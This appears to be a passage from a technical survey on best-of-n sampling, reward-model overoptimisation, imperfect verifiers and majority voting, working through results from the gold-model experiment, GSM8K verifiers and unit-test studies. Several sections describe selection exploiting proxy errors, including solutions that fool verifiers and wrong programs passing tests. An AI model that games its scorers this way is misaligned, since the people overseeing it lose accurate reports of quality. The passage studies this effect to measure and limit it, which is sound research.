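Beirami and colleagues showed that the gap is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For long answers, δ is usually tiny and the formula is nearly exact. For short factual questions, such as the capital of France, the formula was clearly too high by about *n* = 20. They also proved that best-of-n beats a single sample at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time when the same scorer is used to compare them. A 99% win rate under that scorer at *n* = 100 is therefore not evidence that the true reward has improved.

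### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the true reward at many values of n would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used these proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to score answers in best-of-n.

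The researchers used one large pool of answers for every n. They sorted the pool by proxy score and calculated how often each answer would have the highest proxy score among n answers drawn at random. Averaging the gold scores with these frequencies as weights accounts for every possible subset of size n.

As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the average gold score rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

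*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. Suppose the peak is at 4 nats, or n of about 150. At n = 60,000, about two thirds of the peak gain would remain, and it would take about 24 million samples to lose all of it.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still held, which they rightly call a "true advance prediction". Neither of the early boosting bounds has a comparable record of predicting new results. However, the researchers could not fit the proxy's own score satisfactorily. The formula also describes averages over many questions, so it may not hold for a single question.

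| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n selected the right answer at n = 10, but at larger n it replaced that answer with worse ones that the proxy scored higher. The gold model also made a mistake, scoring the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far small reward models depart from a larger one, and people might have judged some of the answers differently. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

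Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they lost less from strong selection. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter reference model with a 6-billion-parameter one, selection improved the answers less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

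For reinforcement learning, the curve *d*(α − β ln *d*) fitted better. Rafailov and colleagues later applied it to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fitted well, but so did a quadratic in *d*, the form that Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n. The shape of such a curve is therefore weak evidence about what causes the fall.

Gao and colleagues connect their work to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They suggest that overfitting is a special case in which the measure is performance on a finite sample. AdaBoost fits that description awkwardly, since reducing its training loss further often lowers its test error.

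### Noise that inflates the winning score

Strong selection with an imperfect scorer is not always harmful. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent standard normal variables, and we pick the highest-scoring of 100 answers.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the average maximum of n such variables, which is 2.51 for n = 100. A perfect scorer would therefore pick answers whose quality averages 2.51. The actual scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.55. Quality accounts for half of that variance, so an answer with score *s* has an expected quality of *s*/2, and the winner's quality averages 1.77.

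The score overestimates the winner's quality by 1.77 on average, although it is right on average for a randomly chosen answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. More samples still help, since the winner's average quality rises from 1.09 with n = 10 to 1.94 with n = 200, while its average score rises from 2.18 to 3.88.

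Gao and colleagues give the general rule. If quality and error are independent normal variables, the expected quality rises with the score at the rate

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error has nine times the variance of the quality, only a tenth of a high score's advantage reflects better quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. The largest of *n* normal variables grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*), and the KL divergence grows roughly as ln *n*. The chosen answer's quality therefore rises nearly in proportion to *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. This matches the α*d* part of the fitted curve, without the −β*d*² term that makes the curve fall.

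Something else must therefore have caused the fall in the gold-model experiment. Gao and colleagues expected that it happened mainly because selection picked answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when answers are too long. This was their interpretation of β, and they did not test it separately.

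### Errors that take over the top scores

Another possibility is that large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. The score is again the quality plus an independent error. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is right, for three error distributions.

| Score | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Laplace, scale 1 | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
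|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A wrong answer needs an error one point larger than a right answer does to reach the same score. With normal errors, each extra point reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last, so a very high score almost certainly belongs to a right answer. With Laplace errors, each extra point reduces the likelihood by the same factor of e, about 2.7. With t-distributed errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is right.

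With the t distribution, about one answer in 800 scores above 10, and about one in 900,000 scores above 100. Extra samples therefore keep moving the winner towards scores at which right and wrong answers are equally common, so the gain from selection eventually disappears.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They assumed that the errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. If we keep only answers that score above a threshold, their average quality then approaches that of a random answer as the threshold rises indefinitely. If the errors are independent but have a sufficiently light tail, average quality instead rises without limit, provided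 that quality has no upper limit.

Their main result is that when a model is trained with a penalty on the KL divergence and scores are heavy-tailed, it can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence, by very rarely producing an answer with an enormous score. Best-of-n cannot do this, because n limits how often it finds such answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the tail falls like e^(−*x*^θ), the average winning score is at most of order (ln *n*)^(1/θ). This bound applies only to the score, and the quality can still return to the average if θ is below 1.

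Gui and colleagues derived the corresponding limits for best-of-n itself and simulated it with up to 512 samples. With t-distributed errors of up to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward always rose and then fell. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is still heavy enough to make the reward fall eventually, but it did not fall within 512 samples. An experiment of limited length can't rule out a later decline, and the same is true of experiments testing whether AdaBoost eventually overfits.

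Heavy tails probably don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw in 2022. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for sequences with extreme scores reached only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Kwa and colleagues had not examined OpenAI's reward models, but they concluded that the 2022 fall probably came from errors that depend on quality.

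Kwa and colleagues gave a simple example of such errors. Quality is a standard normal variable. The score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the scorer is unbiased in the usual sense. But scores around 4 almost always belong to mediocre answers with large errors. By direct calculation, the average quality is about 0.9 at a score of 1.7 and only 0.3 at a score of 4. As the score grows further, the average tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. A limit of 1 is still far below the average quality that independent normal errors would give.

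*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a condition for a rise followed by a fall when the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal. Right answers must have the higher mean score, and wrong answers the larger spread. The best wrong answer typically catches up with the best right answer at about

*n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ),

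where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. Let right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers a mean of 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. If it is 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. The formula is a rough approximation, but it shows that small differences in spread can change the useful number of samples enormously.

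In the simulations of Gui and colleagues, best-of-n could do worse than choosing at random when the scorer's errors were largest for the worst answers. In one case where best-of-n failed, the scorer still ranked answers correctly about 83% of the time.

Such failures seem uncommon on real tasks with checkable answers. Gui and colleagues examined existing collections of 32 answers per prompt across five tasks, with several reward models, and the few failures at the top of the rankings were all in code generation. They also generated 256 answers to each mathematics problem in MATH-500. When one reward model was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline when given the questions as well.

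### How many times the true reward can turn

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as n grows, the true reward under best-of-n either moves steadily in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem as stated leaves out a necessary condition. Suppose the bottom 90% of answers by score are right half the time, answers between the top 10% and the top 1% are always right, answers between the top 1% and the top 0.01% are always wrong, and the top 0.01% are always right. The success rate of best-of-n then reverses twice, rising from 54% for one sample to 76% for 20, falling to about 6% for 500, and rising again to 99% for 50,000.

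Gui and colleagues proved a weaker result that covers this case. It uses the curve of answers' average true reward against their rank by score. As n grows, the true reward under best-of-n can switch between rising and falling no more often than this curve does. If the curve never falls, the true reward under best-of-n never falls. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the true reward under best-of-n has at most one peak, so once it declines, it does not recover at larger n.

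Only the order of the scores matters in this result. Rescaling a reward model's scores without changing their order therefore cannot prevent a decline.

### Scoring by expected reward

The examples so far suggest that, to keep selection from misleading us, the average quality of answers with a given score must equal that score. An unbiased scorer may not meet this condition, because unbiasedness only means that scores are correct on average for answers of a given quality.

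Suppose the scorer has evidence *T* and gives every candidate *i* the score E[*R*ᵢ | *T*], the expected true reward *R*ᵢ given that evidence. A selection rule that uses only *T* chooses candidate *i* with some probability πᵢ(*T*). The expected true reward of the chosen answer is then

E[ Σ πᵢ(*T*) *R*ᵢ ] = E[ Σ πᵢ(*T*) E[*R*ᵢ | *T*] ],

and the right-hand side is the expected score of the chosen answer. The score is therefore correct on average even for the winner. Another sample cannot lower the highest score in the pool, so with this scorer more samples never lower the expected true reward.

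In the example with two standard normal variables, an answer's expected quality is half its original score. Using expected quality as the score leaves the winner unchanged but lowers the winner's average score from 3.55 to 1.77, which is its true average quality. With the t-distributed errors, using expected quality also changes the winner. An answer with an original score of 2 would get 0.75, and one with an original score of 100 would get only 0.51.

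Ordinary training does not guarantee a scorer that gives the expected reward. It fits one reward function to the comparisons, while the expected reward is an average over all the reward functions that the comparisons leave possible, weighted by plausibility. That average also depends on having the right assumptions about rewards before seeing the data. For unusual answers, few comparisons are relevant, so the fitted reward and the expected reward can differ greatly.

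### How much reward the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the amount of training data limits the gain from selection, the question for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. In their theoretical model, every possible response has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a valid candidate with probability *p*. There are *M* comparisons between pairs of responses, made before anyone knows the prompt. A selection rule may use these comparisons and move up to *K* nats away from a reference model that chooses without regard to reward. Its expected gain over μ is at most

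σ√(2 min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))).

Ignoring constants and *p*, this is of order √(min(log *M*, *K*)). The proof derives one bound on the gain from the KL budget *K* and another from the data.

For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality. The average of any function *f* after selection is at most the KL divergence plus ln(average of e^*f* before selection). Let *f* be *t*(*R* − μ), where *R* is the reward and *t* is any positive number. Before selection *R* is normal, so the average of e^*f* is e^(*t*²σ²/2). Dividing by *t* gives

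gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*). This limit is close to what a perfect scorer achieves. For the best of 100 standard normal variables, *K* is 3.6, the limit is 2.69, and the actual average is 2.51.

The bound for the data comes from counting responses. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and the selection rule has no information about the reward of any other. At best, it returns the best valid candidate among the compared responses, and on average at most 2*pM* of these are valid. The largest of *N* normal variables exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln *N*) on average, and a similar calculation for a random number of candidates gives a bound of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

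Aouad and colleagues also showed that some selection rules come within a constant factor of this limit. If we compare every pair among √(2*M*) responses, we learn their complete ranking and can choose the best valid one. The same order of growth holds when the labels are noisy.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. With *p* = 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the data term limits the gain to 4.17σ, and doubling the comparisons raises this only to 4.33σ. The data term matches a KL budget of 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 samples. Beyond that point, a larger budget cannot raise the limit.

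To test the predicted dependence on *M*, the researchers repeated the gold-model design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

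For the smallest proxy, *a* + *b*√(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while *a* + *b* log *M* explained 99.0%. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log *M*) is almost a straight line in log *M* over this range. A square-root curve in *M* explained only 80.3%, and a straight line 57.1%. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, log *M* explained slightly more of the variation for the smallest proxy than √(log *M*) did, 95.4% against 95.1%.

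Without label noise, statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, but weaker evidence for the exact form. Both *a* and *b* were free to vary, so a good fit does not confirm the theory's constants.

The theory also fits the experiment only loosely. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses they do not include, but in the experiment the proxies had not been trained on any of the test answers. The gains therefore came from generalisation, which the theory represents only through *p*. The gold scores were also not normally distributed, at least for the four prompts that the researchers examined closely. The square-root law may hold outside the conditions assumed in its proof, but the proof does not explain why it would.

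The theory also doesn't predict how far the true reward falls after its peak. Once *K* exceeds the data term, the upper limit on the gain stays constant, but the actual gain can either stay at that limit or drop to zero or below. The 1997 boosting bound had the same weakness because it was also only an upper limit. In the theoretical model, the true reward never falls if the scorer equals the expected reward. The size of the fall depends on how a trained reward model differs from that ideal, and the only way to quantify this is still the β that Gao and colleagues fitted to each proxy after measuring it.

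## Verifiers that accept wrong answers

An answer to a mathematics problem or programming task is usually either right or wrong, so its true reward is 1 or 0, and the scorer is often a verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate. More sampling can make up for right answers that the verifier rejects, but not for wrong answers that it accepts. Researchers noticed the damage from wrong acceptances in 2021 and now have exact formulas for it.

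### A trained verifier for school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained a GPT-3 model on most of the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each of these training problems, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and used it for best-of-100 on the test problems.

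The system, with 6 billion parameters in each model, slightly outperformed single answers from a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters. But accuracy rose only up to 400 samples per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the growing risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Two of them, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman, also co-authored the gold-model study a year later.

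Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer raised accuracy further. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 samples and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

The verifiers also overfitted in the ordinary sense. They did not help when trained on few problems, and Cobbe and colleagues thought this was because the verifiers fitted the correct answers before learning more general signs of sound reasoning. The fall beyond 400 samples was instead due to overoptimisation.

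### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program can pass them all and still be wrong. In one task, a model had to write a program to find the positive numbers in a list. Its program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) takes this example from HumanEval. HumanEval and MBPP are standard sets of short programming tasks, and both have extended versions with many more tests. The paper uses the original tests as the verifier and counts a program as correct if it also passes the extended tests.

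Resampling until a program passes the verifier cannot make a model more accurate than its passing programs are. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct and a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first try, the weak model cannot match the strong one, however many samples it draws. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match GPT-4o for this reason. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This share is uncertain for some weak models because many tasks had no passing program, in one model's case even after 1,000 samples per task.

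*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite pattern on the extended HumanEval tasks. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but the paper measures how many wrong programs pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues plot how many passing programs are correct.

Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks, the strong one solves 90%, and every correct program passes. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is more likely to pass.

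### A formula for success

Let *p* be the probability that one sample is right, *t* the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer (the true-positive rate), and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one (the false-positive rate). A sample is both right and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*. It is accepted, right or wrong, with probability

*s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the system draws *n* independent samples and submits one of the accepted answers at random. If it accepts none, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure. At least one answer is accepted with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. Each accepted answer is right with probability *a*/*s*, and choosing among them at random does not change this. Iyengar's formula is the product:

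success = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*).

For *p* = 0.2, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, *a* is 0.18 and *s* is 0.26. With ten samples, coverage is 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89, but success is 0.66. As *n* grows, coverage approaches 1 and success approaches *a*/*s*, or 0.69. This limit, the precision ceiling, is the share of accepted answers that are right.

One more sample after the first *n* adds *a*(1 − *s*)^*n* to the success rate. This amount shrinks towards zero but is never negative, so success under this rule levels off without falling. With a single sample, however, the verifier lowers success from 20% to 18%, because it rejects some right answers and there is no other sample to replace them. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

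The ceiling can also be written as

*a*/*s* = 1 / (1 + (*f*/*t*) · (1 − *p*)/*p*).

Wrong acceptances usually matter more than wrong rejections. In the example, accepting every right answer would raise the ceiling only from 69% to 71%, while cutting *f* from 10% to 1% would raise it to 96%. The ceiling is also lower on harder problems, falling to 16% with the original verifier if the model solves the problem only 2% of the time.

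*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the verifier, using Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. It compared real tests with artificial verifiers that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. More samples helped mainly when the verifier was strong. The formula gives the same pattern. If *p* is 0.2 and the verifier accepts every right program, the four artificial verifiers have ceilings of 20%, 25%, 33% and 50%.

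Yoshiyama and colleagues also tried to raise *p* itself by training the model on practice problems it wrote for each target problem. With no verifier, this raised the success rate by 35 percentage points, but it brought almost no gain on problems the original model solved at most 10% of the time.

### When wrong answers carry a cost

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. But a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore valued a correct program at 1, no program at 0 and a wrong program below 0. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, even with no penalty for making more attempts.

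This is odd at first, because each sample is drawn independently of the last. In fact, for a single task with known rates, a limit such as five is never best. If a wrong answer costs *c* times what a right one is worth, the expected value of trying up to *n* times is

((*a* − *cf*(1 − *p*))/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*).

The first factor does not depend on *n*. If it is positive, more attempts always help, and if it is negative, the best number of attempts is zero.

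An intermediate limit can be best only when the system is given a mix of easy and hard tasks and cannot tell them apart. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard, and a sample is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table is calculated from these values.

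| Attempt | Easy tasks among those still open | Submits a right program | Submits a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 17% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The last two columns are shares of all tasks. The first attempt settles most of the easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, the system should not attempt the tasks at all.

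The measured results were less uniform than this model suggests. The share of wrong submissions rose sharply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. Those families could use many more attempts when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### Choosing the top score

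For best-of-n, which submits the top-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one, Iyengar's formula sorts the scores into bands. Let *R*_b be the probability that a sample scores in band *b* or lower, and let *q*_b be the share of answers in band *b* that are right. The best of *n* samples falls in band *b* when all *n* are in that band or lower, but not all are in a lower one. If the system breaks ties at random,

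success = Σ_b (*R*_b^*n* − *R*_(b−1)^*n*) *q*_b.

As *n* grows, the best sample almost always comes from the top band, so success approaches the precision of that band alone.

Suppose the verifier in the earlier example also gives scores. It still accepts 26% of samples, and 69% of those are right. One in ten of the accepted answers, or 2.5% of all samples, gets a top score. In the fourth column, only 20% of the top-scored answers are right, perhaps because the verifier overrates a certain style. In the last column, all of them are right.

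| *n* | Coverage | Random accepted answer | Top score, 20% of top band right | Top score, all of top band right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 52% | 56% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 59% | 70% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 53% | 79% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 24% | 97% |

In each of the last three columns, the verifier accepts the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers, so the usual accuracy figures for an accept-or-reject verifier would be identical. With five samples, the three success rates are within four points of each other, but with 100 samples they range from 24% to 97%.

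With real scorers, choosing the attempt with the top score can work better or worse than using a fixed acceptance threshold. On SWE-bench Verified, with 16 attempts per issue, choosing the top score beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points.

### What the ROC curve determines

We can turn any score into an accept-or-reject rule by choosing a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both *t*, the share of right answers accepted, and *f*, the share of wrong ones accepted. Plotting *t* against *f* for every threshold gives the ROC curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, this curve and the solve rate *p* determine the success of best-of-n.

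Best-of-n fails when the winner is a wrong answer. Take a wrong answer whose score is high enough that only a share *f* of wrong answers score at least as well, and let *t*(*f*) be the share of right answers that do. Another sample scores lower with probability

ψ(*f*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *t*(*f*)).

The wrong answer wins if all *n* − 1 other samples score lower. Any of the *n* samples could be that wrong answer, and its *f* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so

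success = 1 − *n*(1 − *p*) ∫₀¹ ψ(*f*)^(*n* − 1) d*f*.

With a perfect verifier, *t*(*f*) is always 1 and the formula gives coverage.

For large *n*, only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is so high that the verifier accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at zero with slope *m*, the success rate approaches *mp*/(*mp* + 1 − *p*). In the fourth column of the table, the top band contains 2.5% of the right answers and 2.5% of the wrong ones, so the slope is 1 and the success rate returns to *p*, or 20%, the same as with no verifier.

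Dorner and colleagues also proved that best-of-n never gets worse with more samples if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the threshold falls. For answers that are either right or wrong, this is the same as Gui and colleagues' condition that a higher score never means a lower average true reward. The curve in the fourth column isn't concave, because its slope rises from 1 in the top band to about 12 in the next.

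This helps explain why accuracy on GSM8K fell beyond 400 samples in the 2021 result. If the verifier's ROC curve had been concave on every problem, accuracy could not have fallen. Unless the fall was due to chance, the verifier's highest scores must have been less reliable than slightly lower ones on some problems. That agrees with what Cobbe and colleagues suspected, but it does not explain why the verifier overrated those solutions.

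Rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time and stops at the first accepted one, has the same limit as best-of-n. If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. In the last column's example, accepting the top 26% of answers takes 3.8 samples on average and succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 50% for best-of-4. Rejection sampling draws more samples only when the earlier ones aren't good enough. However, its samples are harder to draw in parallel, and the number needed varies.

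Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, added a limit on how far selection may move the output distribution from the reference model. They compared an imperfect verifier with a perfect one under the same limit. In the running example, a tight limit might allow the perfect verifier to reach 60% and the imperfect one 49%. With no effective limit, the perfect verifier reaches 100% and the imperfect one 69%. As the limit loosens, the gap between them grows because the perfect verifier gains more, and then the gap stays constant.

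Their formula calculates this final gap from Youden's index (*t* − *f*), the solve rate and the acceptance rate. The gap is 100% minus the precision ceiling, so the example's ceiling of 69% leaves a gap of 31%. Youden's index alone does not determine the gap. A verifier with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0 has the same index of 0.8 as the one in the example, but its ceiling is 100%, so its gap is zero.

### Predicting large samples from small ones

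Accuracy with few samples can be a poor guide to accuracy with many. Suppose a verifier gives its highest scores to one answer in a million. Best-of-100 includes such an answer about once in 10,000 questions, so tests with up to 100 samples cannot show whether these answers are right. Yet they alone determine the accuracy that best-of-n approaches as *n* grows. Dorner and colleagues proved that if best-of-n accuracy levels off below 100% with one scorer, another scorer could match that accuracy as closely as we like up to any chosen *n*, after which its accuracy could fall to 0% or rise to 100%. If we know that the ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall, but it could still rise to 100%.

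The theorem concerns what is possible for some scorer, and nobody draws millions of samples in practice. But accuracy can also diverge between scorers at practical sample sizes. On one GSM8K question, best-of-n with different verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to three samples and clearly different accuracy after that. Over the whole test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples, but their performance diverged with more.

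Their formulas closely matched the measured curves on individual questions. However, they used the same 1,000 responses per question to estimate the ROC curves and to simulate the selection, so the match is better evidence that the algebra is correct than that the formulas can forecast. Gao and colleagues' successful forecast in the gold-model experiment is compatible with the theorem, because a curve fitted to particular reward models can hold for those models without being guaranteed for all of them.

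Iyengar tested the success formula on new tasks using a method called SPLIT, which estimates the rates from a small labelled pilot, usually 32 samples on each of half the tasks. SPLIT then chooses which models to sample, how many samples to draw and how strictly to verify them. On the other half of the tasks, its choices fell 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points short of the best allocation in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

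These figures depend partly on choosing the right version of the method. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier accuracy for every issue lost 2.4 points, while one that let accuracy vary lost 0.3. The fixed rules were also at a disadvantage in some tests. Much of the strongest-model rule's 12-point loss on MATH, a set of competition problems, came from cases where the budget was too small for even one sample from that model, so no answer was submitted.

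A good choice requires only a correct ranking of the options, not an accurate forecast. On MATH, SPLIT's largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, yet its choices lost only half a point, because most of the error affected all options alike. Iyengar also compared the formula's forecasts with those of a power law, a simple curve fitted to the pilot results. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for forecasts beyond the pilot.

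| What was forecast | Largest *n* | Formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random accepted answer, mathematics and code, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Random accepted answer, contest programming, real tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Random accepted answer, HumanEval, real tests | About 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Random accepted answer, SWE-bench Verified, model as verifier | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
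| Top score, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Coverage, mathematics and code | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Coverage, SWE-bench Verified, pool of 175 systems | 167 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The formula did best where success levels off, because a power law keeps predicting growth. Its largest advantage on long runs came with a simulated verifier that behaved as the formula assumes, which is the easiest test. With real code tests, the advantage was less than one point. For coverage, the power law did slightly better than the formula on mathematics and code, and was statistically tied with it on the pool of systems.

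The power law also forecast best-of-n more accurately than the formula for the top score, even though that formula is exact when its inputs are exact. A pilot contains few answers with very high scores, so it gives little information about how reliable those answers are. When Iyengar assumed that the variation in scores was normally distributed instead of using the measured variation, the forecast for 16 attempts went from 2.4 points too high to 7.4 points too low.

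## Majority voting over sampled answers

Self-consistency voting picks the most common sampled answer and doesn't use a verifier to score answers. This removes the risk that a verifier overrates a wrong answer, but a wrong answer can still win if it is common. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Adding samples usually improves accuracy, but on some sets of questions accuracy rises and then falls.

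### From 2022 to current models

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, when large models still made many mistakes in school arithmetic. They gave each model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. The usual practice was greedy decoding, which produces a single solution by taking the most likely next word at each step. They instead sampled 40 solutions and returned the most common final answer, expecting sound reasoning to lead to the same answer more often than mistakes would.

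In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by calculating 45 − 20.

The table compares some of these results with later ones from Montgomery and colleagues and from *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026). AIME is a mathematics competition, ARC-challenge is a set of science questions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

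| Source | Model | Questions | One answer | Vote | Samples per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.1% | 27.7% | 40 |
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 40 |
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion | ARC-challenge | 85.2% | 88.7% | 40 |
| Montgomery and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 32 |
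| Montgomery and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPQA | 56.9% | 63.5% | 32 |
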